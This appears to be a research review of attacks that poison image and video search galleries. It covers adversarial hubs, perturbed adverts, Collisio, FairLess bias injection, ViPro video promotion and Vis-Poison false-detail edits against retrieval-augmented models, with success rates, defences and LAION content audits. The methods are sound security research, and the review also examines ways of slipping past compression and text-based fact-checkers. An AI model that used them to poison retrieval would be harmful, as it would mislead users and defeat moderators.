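With ImageBind, the adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. If every photograph came first equally often, each would do so five times. The strongest natural hub came first 102 times, about twenty times that number. The adversarial hub did so about 207 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

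Adding this one image cut the R@1 of the correct photographs from 48.4% to 10.9%, so the hub displaced the right answer in about 77% of the cases where ImageBind had ranked it first. Where ImageBind had ranked a wrong photograph first, the hub displaced it about 92% of the time. The right answers were probably displaced slightly less often because they usually match more of the caption. The R@10 of the correct photographs hardly changed, falling from 81.0% to 79.8%.

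The perturbation didn't have to be large. R@1 was 85.1% with the usual limit on the change, and still 62.8% when the researchers halved that limit. Quadrupling the usual limit raised R@1 only to 91.5%, so an attacker gains little by making the edit more visible.

### The most and least retrievable images

The idea of an image that matches every query is a little older. In *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems* (2022), Zhu, Ning and colleagues perturbed pictures so that CLIP would match them with a long list of unrelated keywords. In their example, an advertisement for dog treats comes up when people search for a bald eagle or a totem pole.

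Their method raises the lowest score instead of the average:

maximise the smallest of cos( f(x + δ), tᵢ ), where t₁ to tₙ are the embeddings of the keywords

This aim is stricter because the image has to match every keyword on the list. An image optimized for the mean can miss a few unusual queries if it matches the rest more closely.

On MS COCO, with a gallery of about 123,000 images, the altered image came first for every one of 1,000 common words with all three CLIP models tested. Zhu's team had used those same words to make the image, so full captions are a better test. For captions, the R@1 was 88.6% and 89.2% on two CLIP models with an older type of image network (ResNet), but only 41.7% on CLIP ViT-B/32. Zhang and colleagues later saw a similar difference, with an R@1 of 97.6% on a ResNet version of OpenCLIP and 84.4% on a ViT version.

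Zhu and colleagues also made the opposite, a "least retrievable image" that people can find only with a secret keyword. In their tests, ordinary queries never brought such an image into the top 50 results, while the secret keyword almost always brought it into the top five. They propose using it to protect private photographs from strangers. It could presumably also hide illegal pictures from moderators who use text searches.

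Most platforms resize and compress uploaded pictures, which can ruin a perturbation. In a smaller test with ten target categories, JPEG compression cut the R@10 of the simpler most retrievable image from 100% to 0.4%, and random resizing cut it to 0.2%. But an attacker can prepare for these changes. When Zhu's team allowed for them while making the image, its R@10 stayed at 60% or more under every kind of processing they tried.

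### When the query is an image

Hubs do much worse when people search with a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with one picture of each of 200 species in the gallery and 5,724 others as queries. The table compares the hub's results with those for the MS COCO captions, in per cent.

| Encoder | Text query, R@1 | Text query, R@10 | Image query, R@1 | Image query, R@10 |
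|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1 | 99.0 | 5.5 | 87.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0 | 87.5 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 84.4 | 98.9 | 4.1 | 90.7 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 20.0 | 77.7 |

With OpenCLIP-ViT, the hub ranked first for only 4.1% of the photographs but in the top ten for 90.7%. It ranked first just 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

Zhang's team suspect that this happens because encoders keep images and texts in separate clusters. For a caption query, a hub competes with photographs that are all far from the text, and even the correct one scores only about 0.311. The competition is closer for a photograph query, because the other photographs are in the same cluster as the query. The average cosine between two images in ImageBind is 0.292, and two pictures of the same species probably score much higher. A hub that is moderately similar to every query can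 therefore rank first for captions but not for photographs.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two tests also use different galleries. The top ten results make up 5% of a gallery of 200 images but only 0.2% of one of 5,000, so the smaller gallery makes an R@10 of 90.7% easier to reach. The queries are also all about birds, so they cluster more closely than a mixture of queries about kitchens, trams and giraffes would. A hub might do worse in a large and varied collection of photographs.

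Even if the separation of images and texts makes text queries vulnerable, bringing the two clusters together is not a simple fix. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and had the model label pictures. A small shift improved accuracy, but with a larger one the model began to give the same few labels to a great many pictures, making those labels a kind of hub. Methods that narrow the gap through training did better. These experiments tested labelling with unmanipulated images, so whether a narrower gap would hinder an attacker is still open.

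### Hubs for one topic

A picture that comes up for everything will soon attract attention. Zhang and colleagues therefore also made concept-specific hubs, which should appear only for queries on one subject. The method is the same, except that the sample contains only queries about that subject. (An attacker who cares about one exact search can go further and aim at that query alone.)

They defined subjects by word and by meaning. First, they picked 100 words for visible things and made a hub for each word from all the captions that contained it. They also had a computer sort the 25,000 captions by meaning into 1,000 clusters, such as outdoor adventures. Captions in a cluster may share a subject without sharing any words.

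| Type of hub (ImageBind) | R@1, target queries | R@10, target queries | R@1, other queries | R@10, other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 28.6 | 61.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Cluster of meaning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.6 | 18.4 |

Clusters make easier targets because their captions lie close together. If the captions in a cluster had an average cosine of 0.6 (an invented figure), their centre would score about 0.77 with each of them, by the same identity as before. Captions that only share the word "car" may be about a race, a traffic jam or a dog in a back seat, so their centre matches each of them less well.

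Zhang and colleagues call the spill-over from cluster hubs "a modest trade-off", but it is large in absolute numbers. A cluster holds 25 captions on average, and 8.6% of the other queries is about 2,150, so such a hub would come first for some 86 times as many unrelated queries as targeted ones. It would also come first about twenty times as often as the strongest natural hub, which would make it conspicuous to hub scanners such as *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026). Single-word hubs are much better hidden because they come first for only about 50 unrelated queries, which is within the range of natural hubs, but they miss their own target more often than not. Neither type is therefore both reliable and hard to detect. These proportions could differ in a real search engine, which has a far wider range of queries than MS COCO.

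These scores also come from the same captions used to make the hubs, so they don't show whether a hub would work for new queries on its subject. Zhang's team tested this by making concept-specific hubs from the captions of other datasets and trying them on MS COCO captions about the same subject. Cluster hubs had an R@1 of 91.1% when made from captions of short video clips, 96.7% from descriptions of sounds, and even 71.6% from descriptions of birds. Hubs for single words had 67.1%, 58.9% and 18.2%, in the same order, with large differences between words. The first two figures are well above the 28.6% for hubs made from the MS COCO captions themselves, which is odd because an attacker with the real queries should do better. The reason may be that the tests used different sets of words.

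### Without the encoder or the real queries

The results so far are for an attacker who has the encoder. To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues made universal hubs with three of their four encoders and tried them on the fourth. They also tried querying the hidden encoder repeatedly, with up to 100,000 requests per hub.

| Hidden encoder | R@1, transfer | R@1, repeated querying | R@10, repeated querying |
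|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9 | 0.7 | 15.2 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2 | 0.7 | 15.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2 | 4.6 | 22.9 |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 23.4 |

Transfer either works very well or almost completely fails. ImageBind reuses the main image network of OpenCLIP-ViT, which helps explain the two successes. The two models have nearly the same R@1 on the unaltered gallery (48.4% and 48.5%), and an attacker with access to one practically has access to the other. Against a different design, the hub came first for one or two queries in a thousand. That is more than the one in 5,000 expected by chance, but too few to be useful for reaching strangers.

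Repeated querying worked only slightly on every encoder. It also takes a great many requests, which the system's owner could notice or limit.

Zhang's team argue that attackers' need for an encoder similar to the target's may not protect much in practice, because a few encoders dominate real systems and attackers can often guess which one is in use. This is convincing for a company that installs a public model unchanged, but less so for a platform like Mercari, which uses a retrained version of a public encoder, because none of the four encoders tested was a retrained copy of another.

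The closest thing to a field test used an example application for searching with images, published by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The application uses a version of CLIP that outsiders can't inspect. The researchers made hubs with the public OpenCLIP-ViT and added them to a gallery of the same bird photographs. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and was in the top five for 31.7%. With full access to OpenCLIP-ViT itself, the top-five figure was 61.0%, so the attack still worked on an encoder that the attackers had never seen, but about half as often. The application is a demonstration with a gallery of 200 pictures, though, not a shop or a social network with its own filters and ranking rules.

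Guessing the queries is easier than guessing the encoder, provided the guesses resemble the real thing. Using other datasets in place of MS COCO captions, the universal hubs had these results:

| Source of the sample queries | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|
| MS COCO captions | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| Captions of video clips | 35.8 | 76.8 |
| Descriptions of sounds | 10.6 | 41.9 |
| Descriptions of birds | 4.8 | 23.0 |

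Captions of video clips mention much the same everyday objects and scenes as MS COCO, so their centre lies in a similar direction. Bird descriptions have a different centre. Real users mostly type a few words instead of a full sentence, so an attacker who sampled only captions might also lose some accuracy. But the attacker can collect many real queries from search boxes that suggest popular ones.

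All four encoders are from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones such as Gemini Embedding 2 may arrange images and texts differently, and Zhang's results don't show how large a hub's advantage would be in those encoders.

### The content of the hubs

Every hub began as an ordinary picture, but the formula accepts any image x, so in principle the method doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could use any content, though their examples are spam, product promotion and misinformation. On ImageBind, R@1 varied by only about three percentage points (one standard deviation) across 100 hubs made from different photographs and sample queries, so the choice of photograph can't have mattered much. AudioCLIP's results varied by nearly 19 points, which suggests that some pictures are harder to turn into effective hubs with that encoder.

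Nobody in these studies tried it with a violent or sexual picture. Such a picture would probably start about as far from the centre of the captions as any other, since a random image is already at almost a right angle to it. But the photographs in MS COCO show street scenes, meals and pets, and an encoder's embedding of a shooting might be harder to shift than its embedding of a sandwich.

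## Images planted for particular searches

An advertiser or propagandist usually cares about only a handful of searches, so a planted picture doesn't have to appear in every search, as a universal hub does. Since 2022, researchers have tested several ways to target particular searches. The oldest needs a copy of the encoder and leaves a visible pattern on the picture, while the newest needs no knowledge of the search system and produces a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph.

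### QR codes on advertisements

Search engines keep adding new pictures from web crawlers and advertisers. Hu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Towards Making a Trojan-Horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, studied what happens if some of these are malicious. They put a small QR code in the top right corner of 20 ordinary adverts from the internet, then altered the code's pixels so that the adverts would rank high for queries containing a chosen word, such as "cow". QR codes are common on adverts, so a slightly odd one might not arouse suspicion. They also kept the altered code close enough to the original that a phone could still scan it.

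Researchers added a visible patch to adverts to move their embeddings towards the average embedding of up to 500 sentences containing the target word. They used sentences rather than the word alone because a word's meaning depends on its context. Later work on concept-specific hubs used much the same target, but made faint changes to the whole picture instead of adding a visible patch.

The test covered 24 words (eight nouns, eight verbs and eight adjectives) and two galleries, the MS COCO test set and the 1,000-photograph test set of Flickr30k, a similar collection. The encoder was CLIP ViT-B/32, either as OpenAI released it or after fine-tuning on the corresponding dataset. The table gives the percentage of queries for which at least one of the adverts reached the top ten.

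| Gallery and encoder | Unaltered adverts | Attacker has the encoder and similar captions | Attacker has the encoder and captions from the other dataset | Attacker has only the original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, original CLIP | 0.0 | 97.2 | 83.1 | – |
| Flickr30k, fine-tuned CLIP | 0.8 | 77.1 | 58.6 | 18.5 |
| COCO, original CLIP | 0.0 | 82.3 | 77.8 | – |
| COCO, fine-tuned CLIP | 1.8 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 7.8 |

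These scores look better for the attacker than they would with a single planted image, because any one of the adverts could count as a success. Planting many adverts also pushed correct photographs out of the top results. With the original CLIP on Flickr30k, R@10 for the correct photographs fell from 94.9% to 52.1%, far more than a single planted image could have caused.

The last column is relevant to platforms like Mercari, which retrain a public encoder before using it. An attacker who had only the public version succeeded much less often against the retrained one, at 18.5% instead of 77.1% on Flickr30k and 7.8% instead of 44.9% on COCO. Retraining therefore seems to protect a platform quite well, but the altered adverts still appeared about 23 times as often as unaltered ones on Flickr30k, even though Hu and colleagues made no special effort to help them transfer to the retrained encoder.

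They tested no defences, and the planted content was harmless advertising.

### One search in many wordings

An attacker can also target a particular request instead of a word, but people phrase the same request differently. The attacker might prepare an image for "Film about rising global temperatures", but the user might type "Climate change documentary on environmental impact". In *Poison once, fool many*, Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues measured how much this variation in wording matters and proposed an attack, Collisio, that accounts for it.

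For each of 500 photographs in Flickr30k and COCO, the researchers used one caption as the attacker's guess and treated the photograph's other captions as users' actual queries. They then chose an unrelated picture at random, perturbed it to match the guess, and added it to the gallery. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the added picture ranked first under the smaller of their two perturbation limits. The last two columns give the best result for two versions of Collisio.

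| Encoder | Gallery | User types the exact guess | User types another caption | Another caption, with machine paraphrases | Another caption, with descriptions of search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Flickr30k | 100.0 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 94.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | COCO | 100.0 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Flickr30k | 99.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | COCO | 100.0 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
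| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 85.2 | 31.0 | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| BLIP-2 | COCO | 67.2 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 25.0 |

For the two CLIP models, rewording the search hinders the attack only slightly. The geometry in the last section suggests a reason. If an image's embedding pointed in exactly the same direction as that of the guessed wording, its score with a second wording would equal the score between the two wordings. If that score were 0.7 (an invented figure), the image would easily beat a correct photograph, which scores only about 0.3 in an encoder like ImageBind.

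With BLIP-2, a newer and more accurate encoder, the planted picture ranked first for 85.2% of the exact queries on Flickr30k but for only 31.0% of the reworded ones. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 matches images and texts more tightly, so small differences in a caption matter more. The planted picture was still among the top five for 80.7% of the reworded queries.

With Collisio, the attacker makes the picture as similar as possible to several likely wordings of the same request. This moves the picture's embedding towards the mean of the wordings' embeddings. The hub method works the same way, but with a broader sample made up of captions on all kinds of subjects.

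The researchers tried three sources of wordings. Replacing words with synonyms hardly helped, and paraphrases from a language model added one to three points. The search engine itself was the best source. The researchers submitted the guessed query, had a model describe the pictures that came back, and used those descriptions, which added five to eight points. Anyone who can use the search box can do this, although the researchers treat it as an extra power that some attackers lack.

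The gain from averaging is therefore real but modest, and less reliable than the paper claims. Lazzaro's team write that adding wordings always helps, but when they attacked BLIP-2 on Flickr30k with 15 descriptions of the top search result, the success rate fell from 31.0% to 24.3%. They had generated only 15 descriptions. When they used fewer, they could keep only those closest to the guessed query, but using all 15 probably included some that had strayed from the subject.

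How a system scores its candidates can matter more to the attack's success than how the query is worded. BLIP-2 can also rank pictures with a matching score, which it computes by processing the image and the query together instead of comparing their separate embeddings. When the search used this score but the attacker had prepared for cosine similarity, the planted picture came first for only 4.7% of reworded queries on Flickr30k and 2.2% on COCO. It still reached the top five for 71.8% on Flickr30k and 37.4% on COCO. A person looking at a page of results would therefore often see the picture, but a program that uses only the first result would rarely retrieve it.

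A picture planted for particular searches can also appear in searches the attacker did not target. With the larger perturbation limit, one planted picture lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's R@1 for other queries on Flickr30k from 61.1% to 58.3%, displacing the right photograph from first place in about one in 36 unrelated searches. With BLIP-2, R@1 fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

### How well compression and retraining work

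Lazzaro and colleagues tried two defences against Collisio. The simpler one is to compress every picture as a JPEG before computing its embedding, which removes some of the fine detail that a perturbation depends on. Light compression worked against small perturbations but less well against large ones, and stronger compression worked against both. The strongest setting reduced retrieval accuracy only slightly, with CLIP ViT-B/16's R@1 on Flickr30k dropping from 61.2% to 58.0%.

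The other defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the encoder further on perturbed images so that small changes to the pixels move the embedding less. Lazzaro's team tested two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 that other researchers had trained this way. The more strongly trained version kept the planted picture's first-place rate below 20% in both galleries, even when the team allowed changes four times as large as in the table. With changes that large, though, the picture still reached the top five for more than 40% of queries on Flickr30k. The stronger version is also less accurate, with an R@1 of 62.4% against 67.5% for the weaker one. The team didn't test the same CLIP without this training, so the total loss of accuracy is unclear.

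Large perturbations on the ordinary CLIP were spread over the whole picture and had little to do with the query, while those on these retrained encoders were concentrated on the main subject. In one example, a child's face came to look like an adult's. With the retrained encoders, the attacker partly had to change what the picture showed, which gives a human moderator something to notice.

Lazzaro's team made the planted pictures directly on the retrained encoders, so those results hold even against an attacker who has a full copy of the encoder. But the team did not allow for JPEG compression when making the pictures, and Zhu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who does can make pictures that survive it. The encouraging results for compression therefore apply to attackers who don't allow for it.

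The paper also gives one example of the feared case, in which a pornographic picture replaces the proper result for a harmless query. All the success rates come from ordinary pictures chosen at random from the two datasets, so they don't show how often a pornographic or violent picture would succeed.

### Changing who appears in the results

A picture that fits the search can mislead users without looking out of place the way a random top result would. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, tested an attack called FairLess that changes which people a search shows. For a query about a female soccer player, for example, the attack promotes a picture of a male one.

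The attacker takes a collection of photographs labelled by gender or skin tone, picks the best match for the query that shows someone from the other group, and perturbs it in the same way as Collisio. The tests used COCO photographs of people, with galleries of 3,000 for gender and 975 for skin tone. The planted images were a biased selection of harmless pictures.

In a gallery with equal numbers of men and women, the planted picture ranked first for 99.2% of queries with CLIP ViT-B/16, 77.1% with BLIP-2, and 14.7% when BLIP-2 used its matching score. Two versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to reduce gender bias gave no protection, with rates of 99.7% and 100%. Their retraining corrects for bias in ordinary data and was not designed to resist perturbations.

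Starting with a relevant picture makes the attacker's work easier. Lazzaro and colleagues repeated the test with a far smaller perturbation, and the planted picture still came first for 43.1% of the gender queries and reached the top five for 74.6%. Some of this success is not due to the perturbation, because the best match from the other group would often rank high without it.

The FairLess experiments also show the paraphrase problem more clearly. The table gives the first-place rate, as a percentage, for CLIP ViT-B/16 on the balanced gender gallery.

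| What the attacker aims at | Usual perturbation | Very small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| The user's exact query | 100.0 | 76.8 |
| One other caption of the same photograph | 94.0 | 29.6 |
| That caption and ten machine paraphrases | 95.2 | 29.6 |
| That caption and other people's captions of the photograph | 99.2 | 43.1 |

With the very small perturbation, a different wording cuts the success rate by more than half. Captions by other people recover some of the loss, but machine paraphrases recover none, probably because a paraphrase mentions the same things in different words, whereas a second person describing the same photograph mentions different things, such as the hat instead of the ball. In both papers, the "other wordings" are captions by other people. A user who types "movie" instead of "film" would probably stay closer to the attacker's guess, so these tests may overstate how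 much rewording protects people. Very short queries could have the opposite effect, but neither paper tested them.

In the gallery with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, the very small perturbation succeeded more often against queries for photographs of dark-skinned people. Before the attack, CLIP ViT-B/16 was 10.1 points better at finding the right photograph when it showed a light-skinned person. The attack widened this gap to 16.5 points.

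Most of the captions in the skin-tone test probably don't mention skin colour. If someone searches for "a man riding a wave" and sees a light-skinned surfer, that single result is not wrong. The harm would come from the same substitution across many searches, and neither a moderator nor a classifier of harmful images would flag any one picture.

Lazzaro's team also planted five pictures at once. With the usual perturbation, these pushed the right photograph out of the top five for 99.9% of the gender queries. With the very small perturbation, the team reports a success rate of 59.7%, but this counts every query for which the right photograph was missing, including the 47.1% for which it was already missing before the attack. The planted pictures therefore account for only about 13 percentage points.

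JPEG compression was the only defence tested, and it worked partially. At the strongest setting, the planted picture's first-place rate fell from 99.2% to 44.3%. The right photograph came first for 17.5% of queries, compared with almost none when the attack was left uncompressed and 29.2% when there was no attack. These figures may understate the effect of compression, since it can't lower the rank of a picture that is relevant in its own right.

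### Promoting a video for several searches

Someone who wants views for a video needs it to appear for many related searches. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, tested this kind of promotion with an attack called ViPro. They promoted videos only for related queries, reasoning that a cooking video among sports results would expose the attacker.

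The researchers picture a sphere around each query that reaches as far as the closest video. A new video comes first for that query only if it gets inside the sphere, so to come first for ten queries, it has to be inside all ten spheres at once. The spheres might not all overlap, in which case no video can come first for all ten. In line with this, even when the researchers removed the limit on visible changes, ViPro's videos came first for only 67% to 94% of queries, depending on the search model.

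The main test used 1,000 videos from MSR-VTT, a collection of YouTube clips. For each video, the attacker used ten related captions to prepare the attack, and the test used ten others. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the promoted video came first, for three search models. In the third column, the attacker has the encoders but not the part of the model that compares their outputs. The last two columns show how often the attack with full knowledge of the model still succeeded after a defence was applied.

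| Search model | No attack | Full knowledge | Encoders only | After JPEG compression | After shuffling frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 4.9 | 47.8 | 8.0 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| DRL | 4.3 | 61.2 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 39.3 |
| Cap4Video | 3.8 | 75.2 | 2.0 | 67.8 | 55.5 |

Access to the encoders alone was nearly enough to attack DRL, but against Cap4Video the attack made the videos rank lower than before. Cap4Video has an extra component that combines a video's frames, so an attacker who leaves it out of the calculation optimizes for a different score from the one Cap4Video uses.

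When the attacker's search model differed from the target's and the attacker knew only broad categories of video, the results depended on how similar the two models were. DRL and Cap4Video use the same type of image network, and videos prepared on one came first for about 26% of queries on the other, up from about 1%. Videos prepared on Singularity, which uses a different network, gained almost nothing on either. Zhang's team had already found the same pattern with hubs.

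JPEG compression weakened ViPro much less than it weakened FairLess. One reason may be that ViPro could change each pixel by four times as much. Shuffling some frames worked better on two of the three models but still left the promoted video first for more than a third of queries. Tian and colleagues also asked 17 experts which of three attacks was hardest to see, and the experts chose ViPro in 43% of cases. The answers only compare the attacks with each other, so they don't show whether viewers would notice anything wrong with a ViPro video.

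The promoted videos were ordinary clips from the datasets. Tian's team did not test the attack on a commercial platform. They expect it would be hard there, because sites like YouTube also rely on viewing patterns, clicks and transcripts of the soundtrack. They think the danger is greatest for newly uploaded videos, which have no viewing history, so a platform must judge them mainly by what they show.

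### A false detail in a relevant photograph

All the attacks described so far depend on calculating how an encoder reacts to a change in the pixels. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead took a photograph that answers a factual question and used image-editing software to change the detail that gives the answer, such as the number of toes on a rooster. The edited picture is still relevant to the question, so it ranks high with almost any encoder, and the attacker needs no access to the search system.

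The attack targets an AI model that looks up pictures before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It works only if the search returns the edited picture and the model then bases its answer on it. Liang's team measured these two steps separately. They planted 1,260 edited pictures, one for each question, in galleries of COCO or Flickr30k photographs. The table shows how often, in per cent, the edited picture came first in the COCO galleries. Some systems compared the question with the pictures directly, while others searched captions that an AI model had written for the pictures.

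| Search method | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 30,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.7 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| Pictures, SigLIP large | 92.6 | 82.1 | 76.8 |
| Pictures, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.6 | 88.6 | 84.1 |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1 | 65.1 | 57.2 |
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8 | 85.2 | 79.8 |

The rate of wrong answers is lower. With 30,000 items, the search returned the edited picture and the model gave the false answer in 40% to 65% of cases.

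A more accurate encoder does not help against this attack. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a current encoder, returned the edited picture more often than CLIP did, because it is better at finding relevant pictures and the edited one is relevant. BLIP-2's greater accuracy had made Collisio harder to carry out, but the picture planted in that attack was unrelated to the query.

The retrieval rates, however, are a poor measure of the manipulation's effect. The questions came from another dataset and had subjects as specific as the beak of the blue-chinned sapphire, a hummingbird. A gallery of everyday photographs contains few pictures that match such questions, so an unedited photograph of the bird would probably have come first about as often. In an encyclopaedia with several genuine photographs of the same bird, the edited one would have to outrank those as well. The rates fall as the gallery grows,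 which suggests that the number of other pictures matters even when most of them are irrelevant.

Liang and colleagues designed the attack to get past safeguards that check text. The attacker supplies no text, and when the system captions the picture, the caption usually describes the whole scene and leaves out the altered detail, so a text-based fact-checker has nothing false to detect. JPEG compression presumably wouldn't stop the attack either, because the edit changes what the picture shows and would survive compression.

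The planted content was a false fact. The same method could not easily bring a violent picture to someone searching for kittens, because the picture would not be relevant to the search. It might work for searches whose unmanipulated results are already close to violent, such as "boxing match" or "battlefield", but none of these experiments tested that.

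## What the tests measure and what they leave out

The failure people fear most has three elements: the query is benign, someone has manipulated an image to rank high, and that image is harmful. If any one is missing, the problem changes. A violent picture is a reasonable result for someone who asked for violence. If nobody manipulated the gallery, the fault lies with the collection or the encoder, and a defence against attackers won't help. If the planted image is an advert for dog treats, the user is annoyed but not harmed.

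The gallery attacks described so far involve benign queries and a manipulated item, but almost never a harmful image. Harmful images appear in two other lines of research. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues tested encoders they had retrained to avoid harmful content, using a method much like that of *Safe-CLIP* (2023). In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed everyday words into a search engine for web images and looked at the results.

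| Test | Benign query? | Manipulated item? | Harmful image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger captions, Park and colleagues | Yes, a photograph | Yes, a caption | No, the results are text |
| Blended and patched photographs, Park and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, everyday photographs |
| Adversarial hubs, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, everyday photographs |
| Collisio, Lazzaro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In one example only |
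| Promoted videos, Tian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, ordinary clips |
| Edited details, Liang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, false facts |
| Retrained encoders, *Safe-CLIP* and Poppi and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Web dataset audit, Birhane and colleagues | Mostly | No | Yes |

### Harmful images for people who ask for them

Poppi's team put safe and unsafe items into one pool, searched it with unsafe queries, and counted how often the top result was harmful. In their main text-to-image test, the original CLIP ranked a harmful image first for 95.2% of queries. But the pool contained a picture that an image generator had made from each query, so if a query described a beating, a picture of that beating was the correct result. The rate was 48% to 57% when the harmful images were real ones from three existing collections rather than pictures made to fit the queries.

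These tests measure whether a retrained encoder can redirect people who ask for harmful content, but not what it retrieves for people who make harmless requests, such as for a picture of a kitchen.

ViSUv2, a dataset built by Poppi's team, could be used to measure how often an encoder returns harmful pictures for benign requests when there is no attacker. Each real photograph and caption in the dataset has a generated counterpart, and the generated caption and picture have separate safety labels. In 8.4% of the generated pairs, the caption is safe but the picture isn't. For example, a harmless caption about an operating room might produce a disturbing picture of surgery. These safe captions could serve as queries, and there would be roughly 670 of them if the 8,000 test items include the same share of such pairs. But the ViSUv2 retrieval test used only queries from pairs in which both the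 caption and the picture were unsafe.

### Conflicting descriptions of RSMS

Park and colleagues define RSMS, the main score for the danger captions, as the percentage of added captions and images that rank first, but their scores only make sense as a percentage of queries. With 25,000 added captions and 5,000 queries, at most 20% of the captions could rank first, yet the published scores go up to 55.62%.

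A more serious confusion appears in *Seeing Through Circuits*, which used the danger captions to test a way of suppressing weapon-related activity in an encoder. The notes to two of its tables describe RSMS as "retrieval of danger-class images for benign queries", but the appendix describes it as the share of benign image queries for which a danger caption ranks among the top k results. The appendix is correct, because Park's team altered only captions in the Danger set, so there are no danger images to retrieve. Someone who read only the tables would think that about one harmless search in nine returned a picture of a weapon, when it actually returned a false caption. The discussion section adds to this impression by calling these results "safety violations".

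Park's team counted only the top result. The later paper refers to the top k without giving a value for k, but its score of 11.68% for the unmodified encoder probably also comes from the top result alone. The right caption reached the top ten for 78% of photographs, and every right caption has a near-copy in the gallery, so counting danger captions anywhere in the top ten should have produced a score far higher than 12%.

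### The closest studies

No published study appears to measure how often a manipulated, harmful image reaches people who made a benign query. The closest evidence is a pornographic example that Lazzaro and colleagues give, but one example can't show how often an attack would succeed.

Most newer work on planted images addresses other problems. *FAIRP* (2026) considers an attacker who can add pictures to a collection but no text, which is a realistic restriction for many platforms. But the target is a system that answers questions, and 801 of the 1,000 queries are about things that aren't visible in a picture, such as who owns a building.

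The hub tests used ordinary pictures. A violent picture may well be as effective against an encoder with no filter, but a filter that lets through a perturbed harmless picture might stop a perturbed violent one.

The gap exists partly for practical reasons. Poppi's team write that ethical and practical constraints prevent researchers from collecting real unsafe content at scale, which is why ViSUv2 relies on generated pictures. But the team also tested 3,000 real harmful images from existing collections, and Zhang and colleagues have published their code for making hubs. Researchers could combine the images and the code on a private copy of a search system, without showing the results to any user.

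### Harmful results without an attacker

Innocent searches can return harmful images even when nobody has attacked the system. The best-known evidence concerns LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 414 million images and their alt text. Its makers took the pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and kept those whose image and text had CLIP embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They also put a search page online, and users soon complained that it kept returning violent and pornographic pictures, even for seemingly harmless searches.

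In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues used the page to search for words such as "big", "small", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"). All of these searches returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some of the pictures showed rape.

The audit doesn't report what share of the results was pornographic, so it gives no exposure rate. To find out whether the pornographic results came from the search software or the dataset, the auditors counted words in the dataset's records. The table shows how many records contained each search word, and how many of those also had one of seven terms, such as "porn" or "sex", in the text or web address.

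| Search word | Matching records | Also containing one of the seven terms |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (of South Asian origin) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

LAION's makers had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe, so unsafe material seems to be far more common with these words than in the dataset overall. But the count is crude. One of the seven terms is "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel", so the check flagged many harmless records if it matched parts of words. It also missed any pornographic picture with an innocent description.

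Still, the counts suggest that for some innocent words, much of the matching material on the web may be pornography, and a search engine that works as designed will return it. The rate of harmful results without an attack (the base rate) must therefore vary a great deal between queries. It could be high for "Latina" and close to zero for "red canvas shoes".

Later audits examined what the datasets contain rather than what a search returns. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) and its later version, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), used software that detects hateful language. Hateful content made up a larger share of LAION-2B-en, a dataset of about two billion image-text pairs, than of the smaller LAION-400M. A researcher named Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in the still larger LAION-5B. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), this led to the dataset's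 removal in December 2023.

No later audit seems to have repeated the 2021 searches and counted the harmful results. How often benign queries return harmful images is therefore unknown, even for LAION. Commercial search engines have different collections and their own filters.

### Exposures with and without an attack

If harmful images turn up anyway, a test that only counts them after an attack will blame the attack for some that would have appeared without it, much as one of the FairLess success rates included photographs that were already missing. The useful number is a difference, measured on the same queries:

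exposures caused by the attack = searches that return a harmful image with the attack − searches that return one without it

In an invented example, people make a million benign searches, and 0.2% of them return at least one harmful image in the top ten without any attack. An attacker then plants one violent picture aimed at a topic that makes up 0.5% of the searches. The picture reaches the top ten for 60% of searches on that topic and, by accident, for 0.1% of the others.

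| Invented figures | Searches on the topic | Other searches | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
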